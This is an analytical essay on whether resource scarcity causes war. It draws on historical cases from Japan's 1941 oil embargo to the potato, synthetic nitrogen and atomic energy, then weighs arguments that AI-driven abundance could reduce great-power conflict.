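Japan's attack on the United States is the hardest case to explain for those who think states don't fight over resources. Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off most of its oil supply. In December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began to conquer Southeast Asia, where the Dutch East Indies had the oil it needed.

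Meierding agrees that Japan invaded the East Indies for oil, but she considers the invasion a campaign within the war in China. Without that war, she argues, Japan wouldn't have needed to seize oil. Lebow likewise calls the embargo a dilemma of Japan's own making, because it was a response to Japan's drive for dominance in Asia. Colgan finds this unpersuasive because Japan's attack brought in new enemies, including the United States, and turned a regional war into a much larger one.

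Meierding's distinction helps explain why wars begin, but it is less helpful for judging the risk of catastrophic war, which includes the risk that a regional war becomes a world war. Japan's shortage of oil mattered a great deal to that risk. Many Japanese leaders believed they had to go to war before they became unable to fight. Their oil reserves were shrinking every month, which gave them the same reason to attack as a state facing a rising rival.

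But the world had plenty of oil in 1941. Japan was short of it because its main supplier, the United States, had stopped selling for political reasons. This is the type of scarcity Copeland describes, and greater world production would not have relieved it, though production at home might have. If Japan could have made its own cheap fuel, it would have had much less reason to attack the United States that December. It could also have continued its war in China for longer, and the embargo would have given Washington little influence over it. Self-sufficiency would probably have made a Pacific war less likely in 1941, but it would not have settled the dispute over China.

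### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 looks like a simple theft of oil, and Lebow believes the pursuit of wealth was undoubtedly a major reason for it. Even Meierding acknowledges that it may be an exception to her rule. Iraq was heavily in debt after its war with Iran, and falling oil prices were reducing its income. Saddam Hussein blamed Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates for exceeding their agreed production quotas and for refusing to cancel Iraq's war debts.

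Meierding concludes from records captured by American forces in 2003 that Saddam also had a deeper motive for invading Kuwait, which was fear of the United States. Saddam had believed since the 1970s that the United States wanted to remove him, and by 1990 he thought it was organising the economic crisis for that purpose. After a meeting with the American ambassador failed to change his mind, he decided that taking Kuwait was his only way to survive.

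That conclusion seems too strong. Even if fear made Saddam desperate, he attacked Kuwait because he wanted its oil to escape the crisis. Colgan points out that the invasion seems to fit Meierding's own definition of a classic oil war. He also argues that Iraq's oil may have mattered as much as Kuwait's, since it let Saddam buy off and repress his opponents and so stay in office after two costly wars.

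Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 supports the scarcity argument less than it may seem to, because Iraq's complaint was that oil had become too cheap. A glut was ruining the Iraqi government's finances, and it invaded partly to get prices back up. Kuwait would not have been worth invading if oil had been worthless, but its oil was still valuable enough to steal. A gradual shift to abundant energy could put other exporters in the same position as Iraq for years.

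### Income, climate and civil war

Civil wars are far more common than wars between states, so researchers can measure more precisely how scarcity affects them. They often look at changes in weather or world prices, which local fighting does not cause.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies of violence ranging from assaults to civil wars. When temperature or rainfall moved one standard deviation (a fairly typical amount) towards hotter or more extreme conditions, violence between individuals rose by a median estimate of 4 percent and conflict between groups by 14 percent. Buhaug and colleagues (2014) replied in *One effect to rule them all?* that the selection of studies favoured large effects, and that averaging such different kinds of violence and climate made little sense. Even if the estimates are right, they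 do not show that scarcity is the cause, because heat can ruin crops but may also make people more aggressive.

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compares Colombian municipalities that depended on different products. When coffee prices fell in the 1990s, wages fell and violence increased more in the places that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in the places that produced oil. Coffee needs many workers, so the first result fits the opportunity-cost effect, in which people with lower wages have less to lose by fighting. Oil needs few workers but brings in revenue that armed groups can seize, so the second fits the prize effect, in which more revenue gives groups more to fight over. The results suggest that a boom reduces violence only if ordinary workers share in it.

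In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) looked for similar effects across developing countries. They found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. The Colombian study also concerned a war that was already decades old. Together, the studies suggest that income affects how intensely people fight more than whether a war starts.

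These findings may not hold for the great powers. American and Chinese leaders don't decide on war by comparing what soldiers and coffee workers earn, and their governments can pay for imports when a harvest fails. The civil-war studies are relevant to a catastrophic war mainly if a local conflict draws in outside powers.

### Wars between great powers

Lebow identifies nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. These wars caused about 90 percent of the casualties in wars involving great powers. In six of them, the state that started the fighting wanted a short war against a weaker opponent, and other powers then joined in. Austria, for example, hoped to fight only Serbia in 1914. The states that began the wars lost eight of the nine.

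The cause of the first attack may therefore matter less than what makes other states intervene. A minor war over an oil field could still be dangerous if great powers have promised to defend the owner or depend on its exports. De Soysa and colleagues, cited by Caselli and colleagues, observe that superpowers often protect oil-rich countries. This protection discourages attacks, but it also makes any attack more likely to involve a major power, as happened in Kuwait.

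About twenty oil spats have occurred without escalating, which is too few to support Meierding's confidence that future ones won't escalate. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of growing into a larger war, there would still have been a 12 percent chance of none escalating. China has had such clashes with Vietnam, but the record contains little evidence of how a clash between two nuclear powers would develop.

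Nine wars are also too few for a reliable estimate of how often resources lead to great-power war. The answer depends heavily on how one explains the Second World War. Those who think Germany and Japan fought largely for land, food and oil can attribute the deadliest war in history to fear of scarcity. Lebow codes the German part of the war as defying rational explanation and the Japanese part as being about security, which leaves little role for the pursuit of wealth. More statistics on oil fields are unlikely to settle this disagreement. The United States and China are too far apart to be included as a pair in the study by Caselli and colleagues.

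In peacetime the great powers can buy what they need, but they may lose access to it in a war. Rosemary Kelanic, whose *Black Gold and Blackmail* the roundtable also discusses, argues that oil is a strategic concern because of this risk. A country with a secure supply has to worry only about high prices, but one that relies on imports by sea could run out of fuel for its armed forces. It may therefore try to control foreign oil in advance. Kelanic expects China to become more vulnerable in this way over the next few decades.

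Meierding expects no great power to start a war for oil, but she thinks China could seize oil during a war with the United States that began over dominance. If the Americans cut off China's oil imports and it ran out of other options, its most likely targets would be central Asia or Siberia. An attack on Siberia would mean war with Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Replacing imported oil with domestic energy would remove this reason to widen the war, if China's tanks, ships and aircraft could run on that energy.

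## What happened when earlier technologies relieved a shortage

Inventors and farmers have relieved serious shortages before. If scarcity causes war, conflict should have declined afterwards, at least where people had been fighting over the scarce good. The evidence includes one careful statistical study, of the potato, and several episodes in which the effect of technology is harder to separate from other changes at the time.

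### The potato

Before industrialization, farmland was the most valuable resource in Europe, and peasants, nobles and kings fought over it. Spanish explorers brought the potato from South America in the sixteenth century, but farmers grew little of it until the 1690s. The potato yields many more calories per acre than wheat or rye and grows in colder places. A family of four could live on about a third of the land it had needed before, according to Kellogg Insight's *How the Potato Ushered in an Era of Peace* (2018). Nunn and Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, attribute about a quarter of the growth in the Old World's population and cities between 1700 and 1900 to the potato. Villalobos and Sevilla (2022), in *Potatoes*, checked that work and put the share of population growth at between a sixth and a quarter.

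More food can make land less worth fighting for. Demand for food is inelastic, so a bigger harvest lowers the price by more than it raises the quantity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a harvest that is 20 percent larger cuts the price by about 31 percent, and farmland earns about 17 percent less. Wages also rise, which makes soldiers and rebels harder to recruit. But cheap food makes an army easier to feed. In the "Potato War" of 1778–79, soldiers could dig up and eat potatoes. Frederick the Great of Prussia had learned the crop's value in an earlier war, when he saw it keep peasants alive while foreign armies ravaged their land.

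Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, tested which effect was stronger. They mapped 2,477 battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa over five centuries, excluding colonial battles and battles at sea. They divided the map into squares 400 km wide and counted the battles in each square in every 50-year period, counting a battle once for each calendar year in which it was fought. They used a United Nations crop model to estimate how well potatoes would grow in each square. They used these estimates instead of actual harvests because harvest records are poor and war affects what farmers plant.

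The researchers then compared how conflict changed after 1700 in squares with good and bad conditions for potatoes. If battles fell from 5 to 4 in a good square and rose from 2 to 3 in a bad one, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 2 battles. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that stays constant in a square, such as its mountains, and anything that changes everywhere at once, such as better guns.

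The effect was large. A square whose suitability for potatoes was one standard deviation higher had 1.74 fewer conflicts per half-century than it would otherwise have had. Squares averaged 1.79 conflicts per half-century, but conflict was very unevenly spread, and one square had 105 in a single period. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.3 to 3.2 fewer conflicts. The reduction equals 0.26 standard deviations of conflict. Kellogg Insight reports this as potatoes explaining 26 percent of the variation in conflict, which is a different and much stronger claim.

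The timing supports the researchers' interpretation. Before 1700, conflict followed much the same trend in both kinds of square, and the trends diverged as the crop spread. Wars started less often in places that could grow potatoes, but they didn't end any sooner. The result also holds when Iyigun and colleagues leave out battles between distant opponents, so potato-growing states don't seem to have simply moved their wars elsewhere.

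Still, land that suits potatoes nearly always suits wheat too (the correlation is 0.96), so the comparison depends on small differences between places. The good squares also had more navigable rivers, along which industry tended to develop early, but allowing for this changes the estimate little. Allowing for other American crops, such as maize, reduces the estimate by more than a quarter and leaves it short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

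The decline the study measures is also only relative. The number of battles in its data rose from 468 in the seventeenth century to 556 in the eighteenth and 694 in the nineteenth, and the half-century that included most of the Napoleonic Wars had the most. The study stops at 1900 because farming mattered less to the economy after that, so it leaves out the world wars, when some of the heaviest fighting took place on some of Europe's best potato land, from Germany to western Russia.

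In an earlier version of the paper, Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017) separated civil wars from wars between states, the distinction that matters most for the risk of catastrophic war. Battles in civil wars fell by 0.22 standard deviations, while battles between states fell by 0.08, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The later version omits this comparison. The study is good evidence that relieving a shortage can reduce rebellions and civil wars for generations, but it provides little evidence about great powers.

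New crops had different effects in other regions. *The Columbian Exchange and conflict in Asia* (Dincecco, Fenske and Menon, 2020) studied 1,278 battles between 1000 and 1900 and found that American crops increased conflict. In a typical area, the gain in potential calories roughly doubled the number of battles, adding about 0.04 per century. More people and towns made the land a more valuable target for rival states and later for the British. The effect was strongest in South Asia, where several states were already competing. *Maize and Precolonial Africa* (Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) found that maize increased population density and slave exports, with little sign that it reduced conflict. In China, however, the economist Ruixue Jia found that sweet potatoes led to fewer peasant revolts during droughts.

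Dincecco and colleagues suggest that the potato reduced violence in Europe partly by protecting people from bad weather. But Iyigun and colleagues tested this and found that the potato had about the same effect in very cold winters as in normal ones. Population growth may explain more of the contrast between Europe and Asia. Extra food lowers the value of land only until the population grows enough to eat it, and in much of Asia the population had centuries to grow. In Europe, the link between food and population was already weakening when the potato arrived.

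### Synthetic nitrogen

By the late nineteenth century, experts worried about fertiliser as well as land. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned in his *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world would run short of wheat. Its 516.5 million bread-eaters needed 2,324 million bushels a year, and the last harvest had produced 1,921 million. He calculated that even if farmers planted every suitable acre, supply would keep up with population only until 1931. Britain imported three quarters of its wheat and held 14 weeks' supply at best, so Crookes urged the government to treat food as a munition of war.

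Crookes's remedy was to fertilise wheat with more nitrogen. On an experimental field at Rothamsted in England, a fertiliser containing nitrate had raised the average wheat crop from 11.9 to 36.4 bushels an acre. He wanted to raise the world average from 12.7 to 20, which would take about 12 million tons of extra nitrate a year. The only large source, a desert in northern Chile, exported 1.2 million tons, and its deposits would last four years at the rate he proposed. Because the air contains an almost unlimited amount of nitrogen, he called on chemists to find a way to capture it. He also pointed out that explosives used the same scarce nitrogen, and that running out would mean "even the extinction of gunpowder".

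Chile had won most of those deposits in a war. In the 1870s they lay mainly in Peru and Bolivia, but Chilean investors owned the company that mined the Bolivian part. Bolivia promised in an 1874 treaty not to raise taxes on Chilean businesses for 25 years. Four years later it imposed a new tax, and when the company refused to pay, the government moved to seize its property. Chilean troops landed at the port of Antofagasta in February 1879. Peru had a secret alliance with Bolivia and soon joined the war. By 1884 Chile had defeated both and held the whole nitrate coast.

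The 1879 war over nitrate comes closer to a classic resource war than almost any of the oil conflicts that Meierding studied, but nobody was running out of nitrate. The three countries fought over a rich deposit in a thinly settled desert after one of them had broken its promise about how to share the income. Fearon would call this a commitment problem. A larger world supply of nitrate would have helped only by making the deposit less valuable.

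The German chemist Fritz Haber found the method that Crookes had hoped for. In 1909 he showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen at high pressure, with a catalyst, to form ammonia. Carl Bosch developed this into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which opened the first plant in 1913.

The First World War began less than a year later, and the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. Germany had prepared for a short war and had only a small stockpile. In the autumn of 1914 BASF undertook to turn its ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and was doing so on a large scale by the following year. German factories also captured nitrogen by an older method, the cyanamide process, so it is hard to know how long the country could have fought without Haber's invention. But the two methods together allowed Germany to fight for four years despite the blockade.

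The invention did much less for German food supplies during the war. Making explosives used up nitrogen that farmers needed, harvests fell, and several hundred thousand civilians died of hunger and related diseases. Britain came close to a food crisis in 1917, when German submarines were sinking the ships that carried its grain. Crookes published a third edition of *The Wheat Problem* that same year. In both countries the shortage came from an enemy's blockade, as in Copeland's theory, rather than from the limits of the world's farmland.

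In 1931 the world had too much wheat and the price had collapsed. Canadian farmers were planting about 25 million acres, though Crookes had thought Canada's prospects greatly exaggerated. Synthetic fertiliser contributed little to the surplus, because most of its growth came after 1945. The Spectator had compared Crookes's speech with the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 warning of a coal famine, and neither famine came. Ordinary investment and new land had postponed the wheat shortage long enough for synthetic fertiliser, the more radical solution, to spread.

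Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that nearly half of the world's population depended on synthetic nitrogen for food. Synthetic nitrogen also ended any reason to fight over nitrate. Chile lost an industry that had at times provided about half of its government's revenue, but it did not attack anyone to make up the loss, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The territorial dispute between Bolivia and Chile has lasted much longer than the nitrate trade. In 2013 Bolivia took Chile to the International Court of Justice to try to force it to negotiate over access to the sea. The desert also contains copper and lithium, so the substitute for nitrate didn't make the land worthless.

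### Farmland and German expansion

While wheat prices were collapsing, Adolf Hitler, who wanted to conquer farmland, was gaining support in Germany. In *Mein Kampf* (1926), he had made "living space" in eastern Europe one of his main aims, along with what he considered the racial improvement of the German people. He wrote a sequel in 1928 but never published it, and an American officer found the manuscript in 1945.

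In his *Zweites Buch* ("Second Book"), Hitler argues that Germany has too little land for its people and that no peaceful solution can last. He thought better farming might raise yields but would soon reach its limit, while Germans would want more because they now compared their standard of living with America's. He expected exports to pay for food only until other countries built their own factories. He rejected emigration and birth control because he believed they would weaken the race, and concluded that Germany had to conquer more land.

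Timothy Snyder treats these passages as central in *Black Earth* (2015), his history of the Holocaust. In Snyder's reading, Hitler saw life as a struggle between races for land and food, and he had to deny that science could end it. If agronomists could feed Germany from its own fields, the case for conquest would collapse. Snyder warns that climate change could produce a similar panic about resources. Some reviewers objected that he makes Hitler's thinking too ecological and stretches the comparison with climate change. They saw hatred of Jews as central and argued that the claims about soil and food served a racial programme that existed for its own sake.

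Both readings weaken the scarcity argument. If Snyder is correct, Hitler would have dismissed evidence of coming abundance because it threatened his world view. If Snyder's critics are correct, Hitler wanted the land for reasons that more food would not have addressed.

The Nazi government's own farm policy supports the same conclusion. *Blood and soil*, by the historian Anna Bramwell, describes a successful campaign to get more food from each hectare, which lasted about six years, until the war. Her sympathetic treatment of the agriculture minister, Richard Walther Darré, is controversial, but Germany did become more self-sufficient, producing roughly two thirds of its food in the late 1920s and more than four fifths by 1938. The government wanted to prevent a blockade from starving the country again, so raising production was itself a preparation for war.

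A food shortage did affect how Germany fought. In 1941, officials planned to feed the army and the German population with grain from the Soviet Union, knowing that tens of millions there would starve. With secure food supplies, Germany would have had less reason for this particular plan. But the shortage was so pressing because Germany had started a war and Britain had blockaded it.

Hitler was wrong to think that farm yields were near their limit. German farmers harvested a little over two tonnes of wheat per hectare in the 1930s and now harvest seven or eight. Germany has about a quarter less land than it had in 1937 and more people, and they eat much better, partly because the country can import what it doesn't grow. Few people could have predicted all this in 1928, but Hitler had less excuse than most for his mistake, because Germany already led the world in making synthetic nitrogen.

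Abundance might still have prevented the war by keeping Hitler out of power, since memories of wartime hunger made his ideas about land more persuasive. But income and secure work would probably have done more to weaken his appeal than a larger harvest. The Depression brought him millions of votes, and it was not a shortage of goods. Some of his strongest support came from small farmers, who were being driven into debt by falling food prices, which were partly a result of the glut that proved Crookes wrong.

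### Atomic energy

Scientists expected more from the atom than from any earlier source of energy. Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who studied radioactivity, realised that atoms contain vastly more energy than coal. In 1912 he warned that civilisation would end abruptly if its energy supply failed. *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach* quotes him writing in 1915 that atomic energy could give anyone who wanted it "a private sun of his own".

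H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which is dedicated to one of Soddy's books, imagined how such an energy source would change society. Atomic power first puts huge numbers of people out of work. The great powers then fight for dominance in a world war with atomic bombs, and nations create a world government to keep the peace only after this destruction. Atomic energy then solves most of their remaining problems, and most people stop working and become artists, according to Ptak's (2018) summary of the ending. Abundance in the novel therefore makes things worse until the new government brings peace.

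The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932, and it helped him conceive of a real atomic bomb. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. A reactor first supplied electricity to a public grid nine years later, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union. Britain opened its first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, in 1956, but the station's main purpose was to make plutonium for bombs.

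In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, for farming and to generate electricity in countries short of power. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that followed, offered research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Between 1953 and 1960, the United States increased its arsenal from somewhat over 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000.

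Nuclear power did not make energy abundant. Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that electricity would become too cheap to meter, but the main expense was building reactors, not fuelling them. Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. It has helped some countries that feared losing their energy imports. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built enough reactors to supply about three quarters of its electricity, although its cars and lorries still needed imported oil.

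Some of the assistance also helped states build weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied that countries with nuclear power programmes have seldom gone on to build a bomb, partly because they attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the early 1960s, and the agency's inspectors deserve some of the credit.

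The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, but cheap energy can't be the reason, since they never got it. Many scholars credit the bomb. In the bargaining model, it made war so destructive that almost any settlement was preferable, but it also meant that far more people would die if bargaining failed. Soddy did not see this as a success, and in 1953 he wrote that scientists shared the blame for civilisation's plight because they had not accepted responsibility for the upheavals their work had caused.

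### Why relief from scarcity did so little to prevent major wars

Synthetic nitrogen and atomic energy both had a major military use well before they relieved much scarcity. This may be a general problem, because an army at war will pay almost any price for explosives, and a few factories can supply it. Relieving a shortage of food or power requires a product that millions of people can afford, along with the farms, roads and power lines to use it. Such a technology can therefore make war more destructive for decades before it makes anyone less likely to fight. Advanced AI also has military uses, and if they arrive first, developing it sooner will not necessarily reduce the risk of war sooner.

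Poor families could grow potatoes in small gardens without a factory, a licence or a foreign supplier. Potatoes also grew underground, so soldiers found them harder to take than ripe wheat. Iyigun and colleagues think the potato probably reduced inequality for these reasons. This may help explain why its clearest effect was on civil wars. By contrast, a country needed large chemical plants to make ammonia and a costly state programme to build reactors, so governments had far more control over who benefited and could put military needs first.

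Expectations about a technology also influenced events before the technology itself could. Crookes wrongly predicted famine, Soddy wrongly predicted abundance, and Hitler wrongly denied that abundance would come. A government deciding whether to go to war has to rely on forecasts like these. The prospect of abundance would restrain its leaders only if they believed in it years in advance, expected a share, and wanted the disputed land or resource mainly for what it produces. Hitler met none of these conditions.

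Advocates of advanced AI expect it to lower the cost of food, energy, materials and labour together. None of the earlier technologies did that, and a change on that scale could have effects that the potato and ammonia did not. But the historical evidence for a lasting reduction in conflict comes mainly from civil wars in an agricultural economy, and even in that kind of economy, American crops seem to have increased conflict in South Asia.

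## How abundance from AI could weaken the incentive to fight

People hoped that the potato, synthetic nitrogen and atomic energy would each relieve one kind of shortage. Demis Hassabis told TIME magazine in April 2025 that he expects advanced AI to relieve many at once, because he thinks most shortages ultimately result from the cost of energy (Perrigo 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

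AI would first help scientists achieve fusion power, much better batteries or new superconductors (materials that carry electricity without loss). Energy would then cost almost nothing. Countries could use it to turn seawater into fresh water, and rocket companies could use it to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for fuel. Cheap fuel would make it easier for companies to mine asteroids for metals, though Hassabis thinks the infrastructure would take decades to build. Competition for resources would then no longer be zero-sum, so one side could gain without another losing.

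Hassabis calls scarcity a major source of conflict but "not the only source", and he doesn't claim that abundance would end war. He expects that people will probably still want power. Perrigo objected during the interview that land is finite and that some people would still get rich from the asteroids. In *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, Perrigo (2025) adds that states would still have reasons to amass resources and compete with their rivals.

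### How far cheap energy would go

Some of the steps depend on more than energy. Modern plants use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity to desalinate a cubic metre of seawater, which costs less than 20 cents at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The water usually costs at least 40 or 50 cents in total, so free electricity might cut the cost by about a third. This would help cities more than farms. A hectare of irrigated wheat needs around 5,000 cubic metres, so even at 30 cents a cubic metre the water would cost $1,500, about as much as the wheat would sell for. Cheaper rocket fuel would reduce launch prices even less, since fuel accounts for less than 1 percent of the price of a typical launch.

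Most of the remaining cost comes from building and running equipment. Hassabis's argument is stronger if AI also makes construction cheap, for instance by controlling robots that build power stations and desalination plants.

But energy doesn't have to be free to make war less likely. In the earlier oil example, a substitute at twice the original price of oil was enough, and even expensive domestic fuel would have eased Japan's position in 1941. Hassabis's case is therefore most convincing for energy that countries can produce at home. It is weaker for asteroids, because only a few countries could reach them, and the first to arrive might gain a large advantage.

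### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler goes further than Hassabis and asks how a vast increase in resources would change what rivals want. In a 2018 talk, he imagined two parties who each hold half of everything there is, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. If the total is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other ends up with 0.15, much less than it started with.

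Suppose instead that the total grows a thousandfold. A greedy party that takes 90 percent now gets 900, and the other gets 100, which is 200 times its original 0.5. An equal division would give each of them 500. Drexler measures their value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same. Going from 0.5 to 500 takes about 10 doublings, and going from 0.5 to 900 takes about 10.8. An equal share therefore provides 92 percent of the benefit of the larger share, without the danger of fighting for it.

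That danger is essential to his argument. A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, and it may lose what it would otherwise have had. Drexler puts no figure on this risk, but an example can show how much risk greed would be worth. Suppose that a failed attempt to take 90 percent leads to a ruinous war, which leaves the greedy party with 0.05, a tenth of what it has today. If *M* is the size of the expanded total and *U* is the value that the party places on a given amount, the largest chance of ruin it should accept is

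*p* = [*U*(0.9*M*) − *U*(0.5*M*)] / [*U*(0.9*M*) − *U*(0.05)]

The top line is what the party gains by getting 90 percent instead of half. The bottom line is the whole difference between success and ruin. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose their value:

| Value of resources | No expansion | Tenfold expansion | Thousandfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the amount | 47% | 45% | 44% |
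| Logarithmic (each doubling adds the same value) | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| −1/*c*, where *c* is the amount (each doubling adds half as much value as the last) | 4.7% | 0.45% | 0.004% |

A party that values resources in proportion to their amount is almost as willing to gamble after the expansion as before. For a party that values them logarithmically, the largest acceptable risk falls from about 20 percent to about 6 percent. That is a real improvement, but a 6 percent chance of nuclear war is still a terrible risk. The temptation to gamble practically disappears only if additional resources lose their value faster than logarithmic value implies.

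The logarithmic case also supports Drexler less than it appears to. The gain from greed, the numerator of the formula, stays at ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however large the total becomes, so the acceptable risk falls only because the party has more to lose. In a footnote to his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that a logarithmic scale values going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 the same as going from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first increase, because they judge future wealth from their current position and the difference between two enormous fortunes seems small to them.

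That is plausible for food, housing and travel. Drexler accepts that it is less plausible for positional goods, whose value lies in having more than others, and he considers the desire for power over other people a continuing problem. Governments also may not want the same kinds of things as consumers. Heads of state already live in comfort, and if Lebow's count of motives is right, those who went to war in the past mostly wanted something other than comfort.

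The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt to seize power destroys the expansion, as a nuclear war might. If the loser of a more limited conflict kept 5 percent of the enlarged total, or 50 instead of 0.05, the acceptable risk would be the same as with no expansion, about 20 percent with logarithmic value and 4.7 percent with −1/*c*. Abundance therefore does more to discourage a devastating war than to discourage a quick seizure of power that leaves factories and data centres intact.

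Military security is a further difficulty. A country with 100 units might live very well beside one with 900, but its neighbour could build nine times as many weapons. Drexler believes that states could build defences strong enough to make such inequality safe, but he doesn't try to prove this in the essay. Without such defences, each side would have reason to want the larger share even if its people already had everything they could consume.

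### Expecting abundance before it arrives

Drexler's argument depends on leaders believing that the expansion is coming before it happens. In 2018 he thought few officials would take the idea seriously. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats draft agreements in advance, so that governments would have them ready when progress in AI shocked them into reconsidering. He suggested that by then a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

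China and its neighbours quarrel over fish, oil and gas in the South China Sea, and much greater wealth could make those resources seem trivial. But they also quarrel over sovereignty, and the sea contains important shipping routes and Chinese military bases. Drexler concedes that even if competition for resources ended, its effects would persist, because old grievances and fears now sustain themselves.

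If expecting abundance is enough to restrain leaders, a delay would not necessarily remove that restraint. Governments that expect advanced AI in fifteen years rather than five might still see a major war as a foolish risk. An indefinite moratorium could weaken the restraint more, because leaders might stop expecting abundance at all.

### A guaranteed share

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both governments should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources afterwards to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

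On average, the two options provide the same amount. The guarantee is better if additional resources matter less to a country as it gets richer. With a thousandfold expansion and the figures from the example, the guarantee provides 200. The gamble offers a 20 percent chance of 1,000 and an 80 percent chance of 0.05. On the logarithmic scale, the gamble is worth as much as having 0.36 for certain, which is less than the 0.5 the country has today.

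Abundance can widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the total to be divided is 1 before any expansion, and each side values its share logarithmically. Each has an even chance of winning a war, after which the winner takes 90 percent of the total and the loser has 0.05, however large the total becomes. With no expansion, each side would rather fight than accept less than about 21 percent of the total. With a thousandfold expansion, each would accept anything above 0.7 percent. The range of deals that both prefer to war grows from 58 percentage points to nearly 99. In Fearon's basic model, a larger prize narrows the range as a fraction of the prize if the cost of war stays the same. Here the range widens because war would destroy most of the prize and because both sides dislike large gambles.

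Such a wide range should make it easier to reach an agreement, but it doesn't ensure that either side would keep one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China would have to agree before anyone knew who would win, because afterwards the winner would no longer have an incentive to share.

Abundance can make countries content with less without making them more confident of getting it, and even a little distrust greatly increases the risk they should accept. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will break the agreement and leave it with 0.05. With a thousandfold expansion and logarithmic value, it should accept a risk of ruin of up to 15 percent to secure the lion's share, compared with 6 percent if it trusted the agreement. With −1/*c*, the acceptable risk rises from 0.004 percent to 10 percent. In that case greed has almost no influence on the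 decision, and the country will accept a risk of ruin about equal to the chance that its rival breaks the agreement.

AI might also make agreements easier to reach and enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could give its secrets to an AI negotiator, which would work out a deal, report only the terms and delete everything else. In principle, this addresses the problem Japan had in 1904, when it couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. But each government would have to trust the system and would need a way to check that the other had given it honest information. Otherwise Fearon's bluffing problem could remain, with governments bluffing to the AI instead of to each other. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help states monitor arms control and make binding commitments. These benefits don't depend on abundance, and some may not need superintelligence.

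MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to expect wealth to promote peace. As people get richer, they become willing to pay a larger share of their income to avoid disaster. Economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic value and 2 for −1/*c*. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite guidance for US government agencies that assumed 1.4. At that figure, the largest risk worth running for a 90 percent share of resources would fall from 12 percent if resources did not expand to about 0.5 percent if they expanded a thousandfold. This supports Drexler's conclusion, provided that governments feel about national resources as households do about income.

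The historical evidence that wealth promotes peace is less clear than the theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) to claim that rising incomes make war less likely. Gartzke argues that rich countries have less to gain from conquering land but can more easily send forces far from home. His evidence comes from countries that became rich over decades, mostly through trade and industry, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when one or two countries become vastly richer within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the wealth from an intelligence explosion could become highly concentrated.

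### How large and how fast

A thousandfold expansion is far beyond anything in economic history. At 3.5 percent a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of world growth, the economy would take about 200 years to expand that much. Even at 30 percent a year, it would take 26. Leaders will see the South China Sea as worthless only if they expect much faster growth, or plan much further ahead than most politicians do.

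MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that technology has added about 1 percent a year to average incomes over the last century. A century at that rate would multiply incomes by about 2.7, though not necessarily within the same decade, because people need time to adopt new technology. In the logarithmic example, that increase lowers the acceptable risk of ruin only from 20 to 15 percent. Anything close to Drexler's figure would require what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots.

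Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI becoming able to outperform humans at most tasks. But AI experts have no special knowledge of how quickly power companies can build transmission lines, and the question assumed that the hardest part of the AI research had already succeeded.

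### What AI has done for science so far

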